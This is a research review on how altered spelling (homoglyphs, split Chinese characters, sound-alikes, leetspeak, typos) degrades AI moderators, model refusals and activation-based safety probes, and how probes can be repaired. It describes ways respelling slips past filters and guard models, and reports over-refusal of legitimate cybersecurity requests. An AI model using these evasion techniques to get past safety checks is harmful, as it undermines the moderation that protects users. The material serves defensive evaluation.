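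These comparisons are loose, because Röttger and colleagues report one score per test instead of comparing each altered message with its original. They also altered only hateful messages, so the tests can't show whether unusual spelling causes false alarms. As they point out, a good result on one of these tests shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin because letter-based changes don't carry over to their scripts. Some newer classifiers still have the same weaknesses. In *Baszta* (2026), a Polish classifier's remaining failures on the Polish version of the tests come from added spaces, homoglyphs and leetspeak.

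### Matched pairs in Chinese

A much larger test, SinoGlyphBench, appeared in September 2026. Wang and colleagues took 980 Chinese messages from three existing collections and gave each one of four labels:

- **hostile**, for attacks on a social group
- **abusive**, for other attacks, such as personal insults
- **benign**
- **context-dependent**, for messages too unclear to judge

The first two count as harmful. The test uses a hand-checked list of substitutions to either split characters into their components or replace components with look-alikes from other scripts. Unlike HateCheck, it alters harmless messages as well as harmful ones.

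Wang and colleagues tested twelve language models from six developers as moderators. Altered spelling raised the models' false negative rate by 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.3) and their false positive rate by 4.7 points (3.4 to 6.1). The test's 176,916 comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would, because each message appears in about 180 of them, with different models, prompts and alterations. To account for this, the researchers calculated the intervals from the variation between messages.

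The models kept only 75.7% of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because many wrong decisions became right. In the results for each label, the models agreed with 50.3% of the labels on the original text over the whole test, well below the roughly 65% on the smaller balanced part. Losing 24.3% of the correct decisions on the whole test would alone have lowered accuracy by 12.2 points (0.243 × 50.3), so wrong decisions that became right must have raised it by 7.2 points.

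| Original text | Altered text | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 38.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 7.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 42.5% |

Some of these changes might have happened without altered spelling. A language model can give different answers to the same question, even when its settings are chosen to prevent this, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models' answers to identical text varied. The 24.3% figure may therefore overstate the effect of spelling on individual decisions. But random variation should correct about as many answers as it spoils, so it can't explain the fall in accuracy or the rise in both error rates.

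### Key words and background

Wang and colleagues also marked the words that determine each message's label, such as an insult or the name of the group under attack. They altered only these key words, only the rest of the message, or both. The models kept 81.6% of their correct decisions when only the rest of the message changed, 77.3% when only the key words changed, and 68.3% when both did.

In the balanced part of the test, 157 messages had the same number of replaceable characters in the key words as in the background. This guards against key words seeming more important only because more of their characters can change. A statistical adjustment for the number of altered characters reduced the accuracy gap between the two conditions only slightly, from 2.0 to 1.8 points.

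Altering both the key words and the background raised the false negative rate by 12.5 points, more than twice the combined rise from altering each alone. That combined rise was about 5.8 points (3 × 6.1 − 12.5), since the overall rise of 6.1 points is the average of three equally large groups. A model may be able to work out an altered insult from the intact words around it, as human readers do, but have much more trouble when those words are altered too.

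False positives, by contrast, rose by almost the same amount whether the key words were altered (5.1 points) or the background was (4.8 points). Odd characters seem to make a harmless message look suspicious wherever they appear.

### Differences between models

The next table gives results for the 157 balanced messages, with both key words and background altered. The first column of figures is the share of messages for which each model's decision matched the label on the original text. The other two show the share of those correct decisions that the model kept after the text was altered.

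| Model | Agreed on original (%) | Kept after splitting (%) | Kept after look-alikes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2 | 98.1 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.9 | 95.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4 | 88.2 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7 | 85.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.5 | 83.5 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0 | 83.0 | 66.7 |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 56.7 | 82.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0 | 71.2 | 48.0 |
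| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 60.5 | 68.1 | 68.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2 | 51.9 | 43.3 |

Splitting characters hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while Intern-S1-Pro lost nearly half of its correct decisions. A model whose decisions stay stable when spelling changes can still be a poor moderator, since even the Gemini models disagreed with about a third of the labels in normal spelling. Still, the results show that current software can read these alterations much better than most of the tested models did.

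Model size explains little of this. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and V4 Flash has 284 billion, but their results differ by only two or three points. Intern-S2 Preview, with 35 billion parameters, kept far more correct decisions than Intern-S1-Pro, with a trillion.

### Pictures and warnings

When a model receives text as a picture, its input is roughly what a human reader sees. Look-alike characters from another script should matter less, because they no longer produce strange tokens. Wang and colleagues tested this with the ten models that accept images. The table gives the average share of correct decisions these models kept, calculated from their individual results.

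| Alteration | As text | As a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes from other scripts | 76.1% | 80.7% |
| Characters split into components | 82.6% | 78.1% |

Showing the text as pictures helped with look-alikes but made split characters harder. As text, the components are ordinary Chinese characters with familiar tokens, whereas a model given a picture must recognize each component and then recognize that two or three of them belong together. The font also mattered. In a smaller trial with the two Intern models, switching to a font with serifs (small strokes at the ends of lines) reduced the share kept from 76.5% to 63.3% for one combination of prompt and alteration, but raised it for others.

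Another possible remedy is to warn the model that the text may contain disguised words. Adding this warning to the prompt, along with a note that disguise alone is not a violation, raised the average share kept from 76.2% to 77.6% for look-alikes in text and from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters. The effect varied widely between models. On fully altered messages with look-alikes, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 48.0% to 64.6% and GPT-5.5 from 66.7% to 76.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62.8% to 58.1%. Adding examples of altered characters to the prompt sometimes reduced the benefit. With split characters, the two Intern models improved from 67.0% to 78.0% with the warning alone, but only to 72.4% when the prompt also included examples.

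Even the prompt without a warning included instructions to copy out the text and reconstruct the intended message before judging it. An ordinary moderation prompt may include neither instruction, so in normal use a warning might help more, or the losses might be greater.

### Reading, recovery and judgment

Each answer contained a copy of the visible text, a reconstruction of the intended message and a label, so Wang and colleagues could look for the first step that went wrong. They counted a reading error if the copy differed too much from the input, a recovery error if the copy was adequate but the reconstruction wasn't, and a judgment error if only the label was wrong.

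| First error | Share of answers to altered text |
|---|---|
| Reading | 24.8% |
| Recovery | 12.0% |
| Judgment | 32.8% |
| None | 30.4% |

The shares depend on how strictly one compares the texts, with reading errors ranging from 16.7% to 33.8% of answers. Many of the judgment errors probably have nothing to do with spelling, since the models disagreed with about half of the labels even on the original text.

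Only 30.4% of answers were right at every step, but 45.3% had the right label. About a third of the correct labels came from answers that misread the text or reconstructed it poorly. A model can sometimes recognize abuse from part of an insult. It may also guess correctly that a message full of strange characters is hostile, but the same guess would be wrong for a harmless message.

### Do the labels undermine the result?

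Two annotators who independently labeled the 980 messages reached an agreement of 0.333. On a subset of 100 messages that received a fuller check, agreement was 0.462. Both scores are far below HateCheck's 0.93, partly because Röttger and colleagues wrote their messages to be clear, while Wang and colleagues used real posts and included a label for unclear cases. Disagreements over whether a message is hostile or abusive also lower the score, even though both labels count as harmful. Wang and colleagues later reviewed and reconciled all the labels.

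A wrong label can't by itself produce a rise in errors, because the original and altered versions have the same label. Random mistakes in labeling would in fact make the measured effect too small. Suppose that a share e of the messages labeled harmful are really harmless. Altered spelling makes models flag harmless messages more often, and for these mislabeled messages each extra flag looks like one miss fewer:

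measured rise in misses = (1 − e) × true rise in misses − e × true rise in false alarms

The same reasoning applies to harmful messages labeled harmless. If a fifth of the labels in each group were wrong, the true rises would be about 9.7 and 8.3 points, compared with the measured 6.1 and 4.7.

However, this calculation assumes that altered spelling affects mislabeled messages the same way as any others. Many of the disputed messages may be borderline cases, where almost any change could alter a model's decision. If so, classifications of clear threats and clearly harmless messages might be more stable than the averages suggest. The models agreed with 89.4% of the benign labels on the original text and 78.3% after alteration. This drop, among messages where models and annotators mostly agreed, is some evidence that spelling also matters outside borderline cases. Weak agreement makes the size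 of the effect uncertain, but there is little reason to doubt that altered spelling increased both kinds of error.

### A million altered messages

The effect on a platform also depends on how many messages are harmful. Imagine a million messages with altered spelling, 1% of them harmful, and suppose that SinoGlyphBench's error rates apply. Compared with the same messages in their original spelling, a classifier would make:

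- 10,000 × 6.1% = **610** extra misses
- 990,000 × 4.7% = **46,530** extra false alarms

There are 76 extra false alarms for every extra miss, even though the false negative rate rose more than the false positive rate. HateCheck's spelling tests couldn't have shown the extra false alarms because they contain no harmless messages.

The second number is probably too high for ordinary conversation. SinoGlyphBench's harmless messages come from collections made for research on abuse, and many mention or quote insults. A misspelled message about lunch would be less likely to look hostile. About a third of the comparisons for supposedly harmless messages involve context-dependent messages, which a moderator might reasonably want to review. Excluding them raises the estimate, though, because false positives rose by 5.6 points for benign messages and only 3.2 points for context-dependent ones.

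### Sound, shape and emojis

SinoGlyphBench covers only the shapes of characters. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight types of alteration, including several based on sound. The researchers started with 2,533 toxic sentences, used GPT-4o-mini to find the toxic words, and altered those words. Four people rated the readability of the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded sentences rated below 3. This left 20,087 altered sentences.

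The table illustrates each alteration with a harmless word. The detection rates are averages for nine language models given instructions in Chinese. The average on the original sentences was 86.2%.

| Alteration | Example | Readability | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional characters | 乐 ("happy") → 樂 | 4.5 | 89.7 |
| Pronunciation in Latin letters | 生日 ("birthday") → shengri | 4.4 | 79.4 |
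| Shuffled characters | 生日 → 日生 | 3.8 | 77.5 |
| Emojis | 生日 → 🎂 | 3.9 | 73.6 |
| Split characters | 树 ("tree") → 木又寸 | 3.5 | 69.4 |
| Similar-looking characters | 比 ("compare") → 此 | 3.7 | 69.3 |
| First letters of the pronunciation | 生日 → sr | 3.5 | 56.5 |
| Characters with the same sound | 生日 → 声日 | 4.2 | 51.3 |

Same-sounding characters produced the largest gap between people and models. They were among the easiest alterations to read, with a rating of 4.2, but models detected only about half of the toxic sentences that contained them. A similar change in English is writing "flour" for "flower", which readers can recognize by sound even though the software receives a different ordinary word. Words reduced to their first letters were almost as hard for the models, but people also found them harder to read. For example, "sr" could stand for many Chinese words besides "birthday".

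Traditional characters had the opposite effect on some models. GPT-4o detected 81.3% of the original sentences and 93.7% of those with traditional characters. These rates cover only toxic sentences, so they can't show whether GPT-4o got better at recognizing insults or became more likely to flag any sentence. The same limit applies to every high detection rate in this test. Yang and colleagues found, for example, that training a model on a few altered examples could make it flag many harmless sentences.

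| Model | Original (%) | Altered, Chinese instructions (%) | Altered, English instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 85.6 | 69.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.6 | 78.9 | 72.3 |
| GLM-4-Air | 89.5 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 72.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 | 70.3 | 59.9 |
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 70.1 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 67.0 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 72.5 | 60.0 | 41.2 |
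| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 44.4 |

The first column of figures also comes from tests with Chinese instructions. GPT-4o's detections fell more when the instructions were switched to English than when the spelling was altered. The wording of a prompt can therefore affect a comparison between models as much as the altered spelling does.

### Why similar tests disagree

An earlier test reported much smaller effects for some of the same alterations. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced 30% of the characters in 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, with same-sounding characters or emojis. They measured performance with the F1 score, which for each label combines the share of items given that label that deserve it with the share of items deserving it that receive it, and is high only if both shares are high. They averaged the score over the two labels, giving a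 maximum of 1.

GPT-4o scored 0.796 on the original sentences, 0.727 with same-sounding characters and 0.754 with emojis. Versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral trained to detect offensive Chinese fell from about 0.69 or 0.70 to 0.67 with same-sounding characters and 0.64 or 0.65 with emojis. COLDetector, an older classifier based on BERT, fell from 0.625 to 0.582 with same-sounding characters and 0.615 with emojis. Only a list of banned words fell almost to zero, from 0.300 to 0.003 with same-sounding characters. The list scored poorly even on the original sentences, partly because Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose many harmless sentences that contained offensive words.

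Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 81.3% to 49.0% with the same kind of alteration. The two studies used different measures and also chose different words to alter. Yang and colleagues always altered the toxic words, while Xiao and colleagues replaced any word that appeared in a general dictionary of same-sounding words, so an insult might remain intact. This fits SinoGlyphBench's finding that altering key words does more damage than altering the background.

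Xiao and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's explanations with those of two Chinese speakers who used social media. In several examples, GPT-4o correctly called a sentence offensive but misunderstood it, while both people could explain it. The models in SinoGlyphBench similarly often reached the right label after a faulty reconstruction. The researchers discuss only a few examples, which show how a model can be right for the wrong reason but not how often this happens.

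### Typing errors in Polish

The Chinese tests imitate deliberate disguise, while *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) imitates the accidental errors in ordinary text. Its 900 Polish test items, 700 unsafe and 200 safe, are mostly answers written by language models. A program made between 1 and 20 random changes to each item, including typing errors, swapped letters, mistakes typical of scanned text, and the removal of Polish accents and other marks. The changes affected about 8% of the characters on average.

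The table gives F1 scores averaged over the safe and unsafe labels. A classifier that labeled everything unsafe would score 0.438, the average of 0.875 for the unsafe label and zero for the safe one.

| Classifier | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, smallest training set | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, largest training set | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 |
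| GPT-4o-mini | 0.847 | 0.805 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.837 | 0.772 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, largest training set | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B, largest training set | 0.929 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.841 | 0.542 |

HerBERT, a small Polish language model that Krasnodębska and colleagues trained as a classifier, was nearly as good as the best version of Llama Guard on normal text and much better on altered text. Training it on more examples slightly improved its score on normal text but made it worse on altered text. Llama-PLLuM-8B, a larger model adapted to Polish, also improved on normal text when the researchers added the largest set of examples, but its score on altered text fell from 0.794 to 0.748.

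GPT-4.1's score fell the most, ending not far above what it would have scored by labeling everything unsafe. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in the family, did slightly better on altered text than on the original with all three prompt types, but its scores were low throughout. F1 scores don't show whether GPT-4.1 missed more unsafe items or flagged more safe ones, and those problems would need different fixes.

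As in SinoGlyphBench, larger models weren't reliably better at handling altered spelling. HerBERT did poorly on an English translation of the same test, so its advantage may come from its training on Polish. The researchers had trained it only on Polish text, while Llama Guard had already learned from English safety data.

The results don't show that altered Chinese is harder for software than altered Polish. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 0.042 in PL-Guard, and its detection rate fell by 18.6 points in Yang and colleagues' test, but the Polish errors could appear anywhere in a long text, while the Chinese ones were always in the toxic words. A fair comparison would need equally readable alterations, placed in equally important words, and the same measure of error. Tests in other languages have begun to meet some of these conditions. For example, *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying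 Korean Toxicity* includes both toxic and neutral text in disguised form.

### Current guard models in English

There is little recent evidence of this kind for English. HateCheck's results are from 2020 and 2021, and Krasnodębska and colleagues altered only the Polish version of their test. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) compares newer systems, including GPT-6 Astra, on harmful requests changed to get past them, but its surface changes are translation, encoding and long passages of harmless padding rather than misspelling. When a request was padded with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text, each of the six systems missed at most 5% of harmful requests.

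That result doesn't show how well classifiers handle altered spelling, because padding leaves every harmful word intact. The Chinese and Polish results make it likely that some current English guard models also lose accuracy on respelled words, but they don't show how much. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Intern-S1-Pro differed so much that an average from other models would be a poor guide to any particular one.

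### What artificial alterations leave out

Random changes to text differ from the mistakes people make when typing quickly. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generated errors designed to resemble human ones and found that models performed differently on them than on simple random errors. A model's score on random errors may therefore misrepresent its performance on real typing errors.

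Deliberate respellings differ even more, because the writer chooses which word to change and can see whether the change worked. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* describes a user who, after the filter blocked a message, sent it again in pieces with "n@me" in place of "name". A fixed test allows the writer only one attempt. If each new spelling had an independent 20% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tried five would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that recognizes one respelling may recognize similar ones, but the error rate for single messages can still make a filter look safer than it is against a persistent user.

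Artificial tests can also make classifiers look worse than they are. Popular respellings may already appear in a model's training data, while a program can generate strings that nobody has ever written. Some of SinoGlyphBench's original messages are also already disguised, because they come from PCR-ToxiCN, a collection of real posts whose writers used sound-alike spellings. Some of SinoGlyphBench's comparisons therefore measure the effect of adding a second disguise.

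Finally, researchers decide how many messages to alter. In a matched test, every message has an altered version, and the million hypothetical messages above were all altered too. Converting the 610 extra misses and 46,530 extra false alarms into an estimate for a real platform would require knowing how many of its users' messages contain altered spelling, which alterations they use, and how many of those messages are harmful.

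## Refusals and internal signals in language models

The classifiers in the previous section only had to label a message, but a chatbot must also either answer or refuse. It may fail to refuse a harmful request in altered spelling because it cannot interpret the text, or because it interprets the text correctly but does not apply its safety training to it.

### Two explanations of failure

Suppose a developer trains a cooking assistant to refuse every request for banana bread, and a user asks for a "b4n4na br3ad" recipe.

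| Can the model read it? | Does its refusal training apply? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It refuses |
| Yes | No | It gives the recipe |
| No | No | It asks what the user means, or answers some other question |

The user gets what they wanted only in the middle row. A model that can't read the request may also refuse just because the text looks odd, as the moderators in Wang and colleagues' test flagged harmless messages with strange characters.

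*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) credits the second explanation to Wei and colleagues, whose 2023 hypothesis of "mismatched generalization" holds that a model's abilities extend to unusual inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. This happens because a model learns to read from an enormous amount of text, including plenty of typos and leetspeak, but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that safety measures added after the main training may not work on all inputs, such as those in languages that are rare in the training data.

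If a model has learned to refuse partly by reacting to certain words, changing their spelling could remove the trigger while leaving the meaning clear. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found signs that models react to words in this way. It examined 2,390 conversations from a cybersecurity competition, where every request had a legitimate defensive purpose. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms like "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The study compared different words, not different spellings of the same word, so it makes it plausible that altered spelling avoids refusals by removing trigger words, but doesn't test this.

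Both explanations can apply to the same model. Wang and colleagues sorted moderation errors into errors of reading, recovery and judgment, and found many of each.

### When the guard reads less than the model

Text that a model can't read also limits the harm it can do, because the same network has to understand the request before it can help. As a formula:

P(harmful help) = P(understands) × P(doesn't refuse, if it understands) × P(answer is useful, if it doesn't refuse)

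A model that understands half of all respelled harmful requests and refuses 80% of the ones it understands can give harmful help with at most 10% of all such requests (0.5 × 0.2). If a new version understands 95% and refuses at the same rate, the limit rises to 19%. Better reading therefore increases the danger unless the model also refuses a larger share of the requests it understands.

A separate guard model removes this protection because one network checks the request and another answers it. Suppose the main model understands 95 of 100 respelled requests and a smaller guard understands 60. The guard then lets through at least 35 requests that it doesn't understand but the main model does. For those requests, safety depends on the main model's own refusals and on any check of its answer.

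Stronger models also keep more of their ability when the input is hard to read. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks, most of which disguised the text, reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%. This was partly because stronger models could decode text that weaker ones couldn't.

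*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, so in theory a guard cannot always close the gap with its model. But the proof concerns prompts constructed to be indistinguishable, and a guard of moderate size could learn to read a spelling like "b4nana".

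Another option is to look inside the main model, which has to work out the meaning anyway to answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) monitors the model's internal state while it writes. On requests hidden in ciphers, the guard model Llama Guard 3 failed badly, but TrajGuard reduced the attacks' average success rate to about 14%, because the harmful meaning becomes visible in that state as the model decodes the request. Ciphers alter text much more than misspelling does, but the same reasoning would favor probes for misspelled text, provided that typos don't disturb the internal state themselves.

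### How well current models read altered text

Tests with harmless questions measure losses of capability and are relevant only to the first explanation. For example, a model's wrong answer to a misspelled math problem is not evidence about its refusals.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 10% of the words in questions from four tests of reading, common sense and math. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

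| Model | Original | Wrong neighboring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Adding filler such as "um" made prompts longer but hardly affected the open models' accuracy. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy from typos when it could reason before answering. Altered numbers, which human readers also struggle to recover, caused most failures in the math test.

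These losses may be overstated. In the main test, swapped letters reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on the math questions from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a smaller follow-up with the same model, test and error rate, the score fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%. The follow-up used 500 questions, too many for chance to explain such a difference.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a broad knowledge test by about 2%. It also tested other small changes to words, such as extra spaces and merged words. Over six tests, the most harmful of these changes lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Small open models with 4 or 8 billion parameters lost between 8.5 and 9.4 points, so the frontier models had little or no advantage. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the largest models lost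 about two points less than the smallest. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relation between a model's size and its tolerance of typos.

The first few errors may cause most of the drop in a model's score. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's score on the same test of knowledge fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of the words contained a typo, and to 68.8% when 75% did.

Models can lose accuracy even when every word is readable. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) left the spelling unchanged and added one irrelevant word, such as "banana", to the end of a question. When models could answer with only a single token, adding a random word reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9% and GPT-5 nano's from 64.7% to 60.3%. When models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from chance, so a strict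 answer format can make a model look more fragile than it would be in conversation.

Typos also often occur with other unusual features of language. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, rewrote test questions to imitate beginners in English with eight different first languages, then added typos. The next table gives scores on the knowledge test at the highest typo rate, with the second-language figures averaged over the eight languages.

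| Model | Original | Typos only | Second-language English only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 42.2 |

For ChatGPT-5.2, the separate losses from typos and beginner's English add up to 20.2 points and the combined loss was 19.7, so typos lowered its score about as much in beginner's English as in standard English. Llama-3-8B's separate losses add up to 39.7 points, but its combined loss was 27.0, perhaps because it was already failing most of the questions that typos would have made it miss. On a test of following exact instructions, typos lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score from 0.784 to 0.529, while second-language English lowered it to 0.643.

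A program set to the lowest level of proficiency produced the second-language text, so the drop in model performance may be larger than most real learners experience. Still, performance drops most for the people most likely to write unusual English. A test of knowledge can't show whether models also refuse these users' harmless requests more often.

### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a model that handle misspelled words. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word it defines, in this case "cygnet". They kept only the definitions that the model answered correctly in normal spelling, then inserted random characters into the most important words, as in "a youneg s5wan".

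A typo usually splits a word into more tokens, so a part of the model that reacts to "youneg" might be reacting only to the split. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a third version in which they spelled "young" correctly but fed it to the model as two tokens, "y" and "oung". They then scored each neuron, a single value that the network computes inside a layer:

typo score = activity with typo − the larger of (activity with normal text, activity with split text)

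The **typo neurons** were the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores. All the models had many of them in the middle layers, which combine information from the whole sentence. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, and the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the late layers.

To find out what these neurons do, Tsuji and colleagues switched them off. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of definitions that the Gemma 2 models solved.

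| Model and text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, normal | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| 2B, one typo | 86 | 87 | 73 |
| 9B, normal | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| 9B, one typo | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| 27B, normal | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| 27B, one typo | 95 | 94 | 91 |

Switching off typo neurons lowered the 2B model's score by 14 points more than switching off random neurons did, both on normal text and on text with a typo. The difference was 6 points on both kinds of text for the 9B model, and 2 points on normal text and 3 on text with a typo for the 27B model. The neurons seem to matter just as much for correctly spelled words, so the name "typo neurons" is misleading. They may be part of the general process of turning tokens into words, which takes more processing when the tokens are unfamiliar.

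The same method gave weaker results for attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The heads that responded most to typos spread their attention widely across tokens. But in the two larger models, switching off these heads did less damage than switching off random ones.

Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt. A neuron that is unusually active on "youneg" could be either kind.

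Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that the pieces of a misspelled word attract a disproportionate share of attention. Directing attention back to where it would go in normal text reduced accuracy further in all four models tested, clearly so in three. The models apparently need to attend to the pieces to work out the word, so directing attention away from them removes useful information. Restoring both the original attention and the original tokens recovered 45 to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models but failed in the fourth, Qwen3.5-9B.

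Neither study tested refusals. They describe how models read misspelled words, and leave open whether safety training applies once a model has read them.

### The trace of a single typo

Probes depend on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it passes through the layers. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), David, Fomin and LeVi measured how ordinary typing errors change these activations. They took 100 harmless prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard, and compared the activations for the original and misspelled prompts in three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so the effect couldn't come from splitting a word into more pieces.

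An activation is a vector, so it has a length and a direction. The typo left the length almost unchanged but rotated the vector at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer. Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by a distance of

2R sin(θ/2)

These rotations therefore moved the activation by 73 to 94% of its length. For comparison, the activations at the end of two unrelated prompts in Llama differed by an average of 34.6 degrees.

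The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. In Llama's last layer, a wrong letter ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final activation by 4.7 degrees, a shift of 8% of its length. Replacing the final question mark with a period rotated it by 7.9 degrees, because that error was right next to the point of measurement.

### What this does to a probe

The simplest probe reads the activation x at one position, usually the last token of the user's message, and computes a score:

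score = w · x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If a typo moves x by a distance d, the score can change by at most d times the length of w. A typo near the end of a harmful message can therefore push its score below the threshold, while one many words earlier has little effect.

David and colleagues trained such a probe for Llama on messages from 29 public collections with 168,440 examples, about a third of them malicious. Malicious messages included harmful requests, scams and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. They then made an average of 3.3 small changes to each test message, mostly near the end. The changes imitated hurried typing, with wrong keys, misplaced capitals and changed punctuation.

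| Measure | Original | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at a 1% false positive rate | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detected at a 5% false positive rate | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |

At the stricter threshold, the false negative rate rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, although the AUROC hardly changed. Most scores barely moved, but the worst-affected 5% of malicious messages lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, so resetting the threshold alone can't undo the damage.

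A larger network reading the same position did no better than the simple probe, losing 12.5 points compared with 12.0. The weakness comes from relying on one position.

Deliberate changes to important words can also mislead probes. David and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2026) in which altering the harmful key words in requests to four open models reduced probe accuracy from about 95% to about 80%.

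### Three ways to repair a probe

A probe can pool, or combine, the activations of many tokens so that one damaged token matters less. David and colleagues tested several pooling methods on messages with errors near the end and on messages with a wrong letter in every second word, a much harsher condition. The table gives the loss in detection, in percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe uses | Errors near the end | Every second word |
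|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Plain average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by learned importance | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| The strongest signals from all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A plain average works well when one or two tokens out of a hundred are damaged, but it was the worst choice when about half were. The last two probes can give more weight to tokens that still carry a clear signal. A developer who tested only with errors near the end would have seen almost no difference between the three probes that use all tokens.

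David and colleagues retrained the last-token probe on messages with random combinations of similar errors, a simple form of adversarial training. Detection of messages with errors rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, and detection of normal messages stayed about the same. Detection was still 3.7 points lower for messages with errors than for normal ones, even though the training errors closely resembled the test errors.

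The effect of a typo fades as the model processes more text, so the probe can read the activation later. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the activation at the end of that text, then removes it before the model answers. A probe trained this way detected 99.3% of normal malicious messages and 98.7% of those with errors. The user sees no difference, and the added step took less than 4 milliseconds when the model processed one message at a time, or 71 to 135 milliseconds for 32 at once.

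Reading later was the most effective fix for the last-token probe, and it doesn't require the developer to guess which errors users will make. But all these figures come from messages that resemble the training data. The researchers also trained probes on 28 of the collections and tested them on the one left out. Even without typos, the five probe types averaged AUROCs of only 0.81 to 0.92 in this test.

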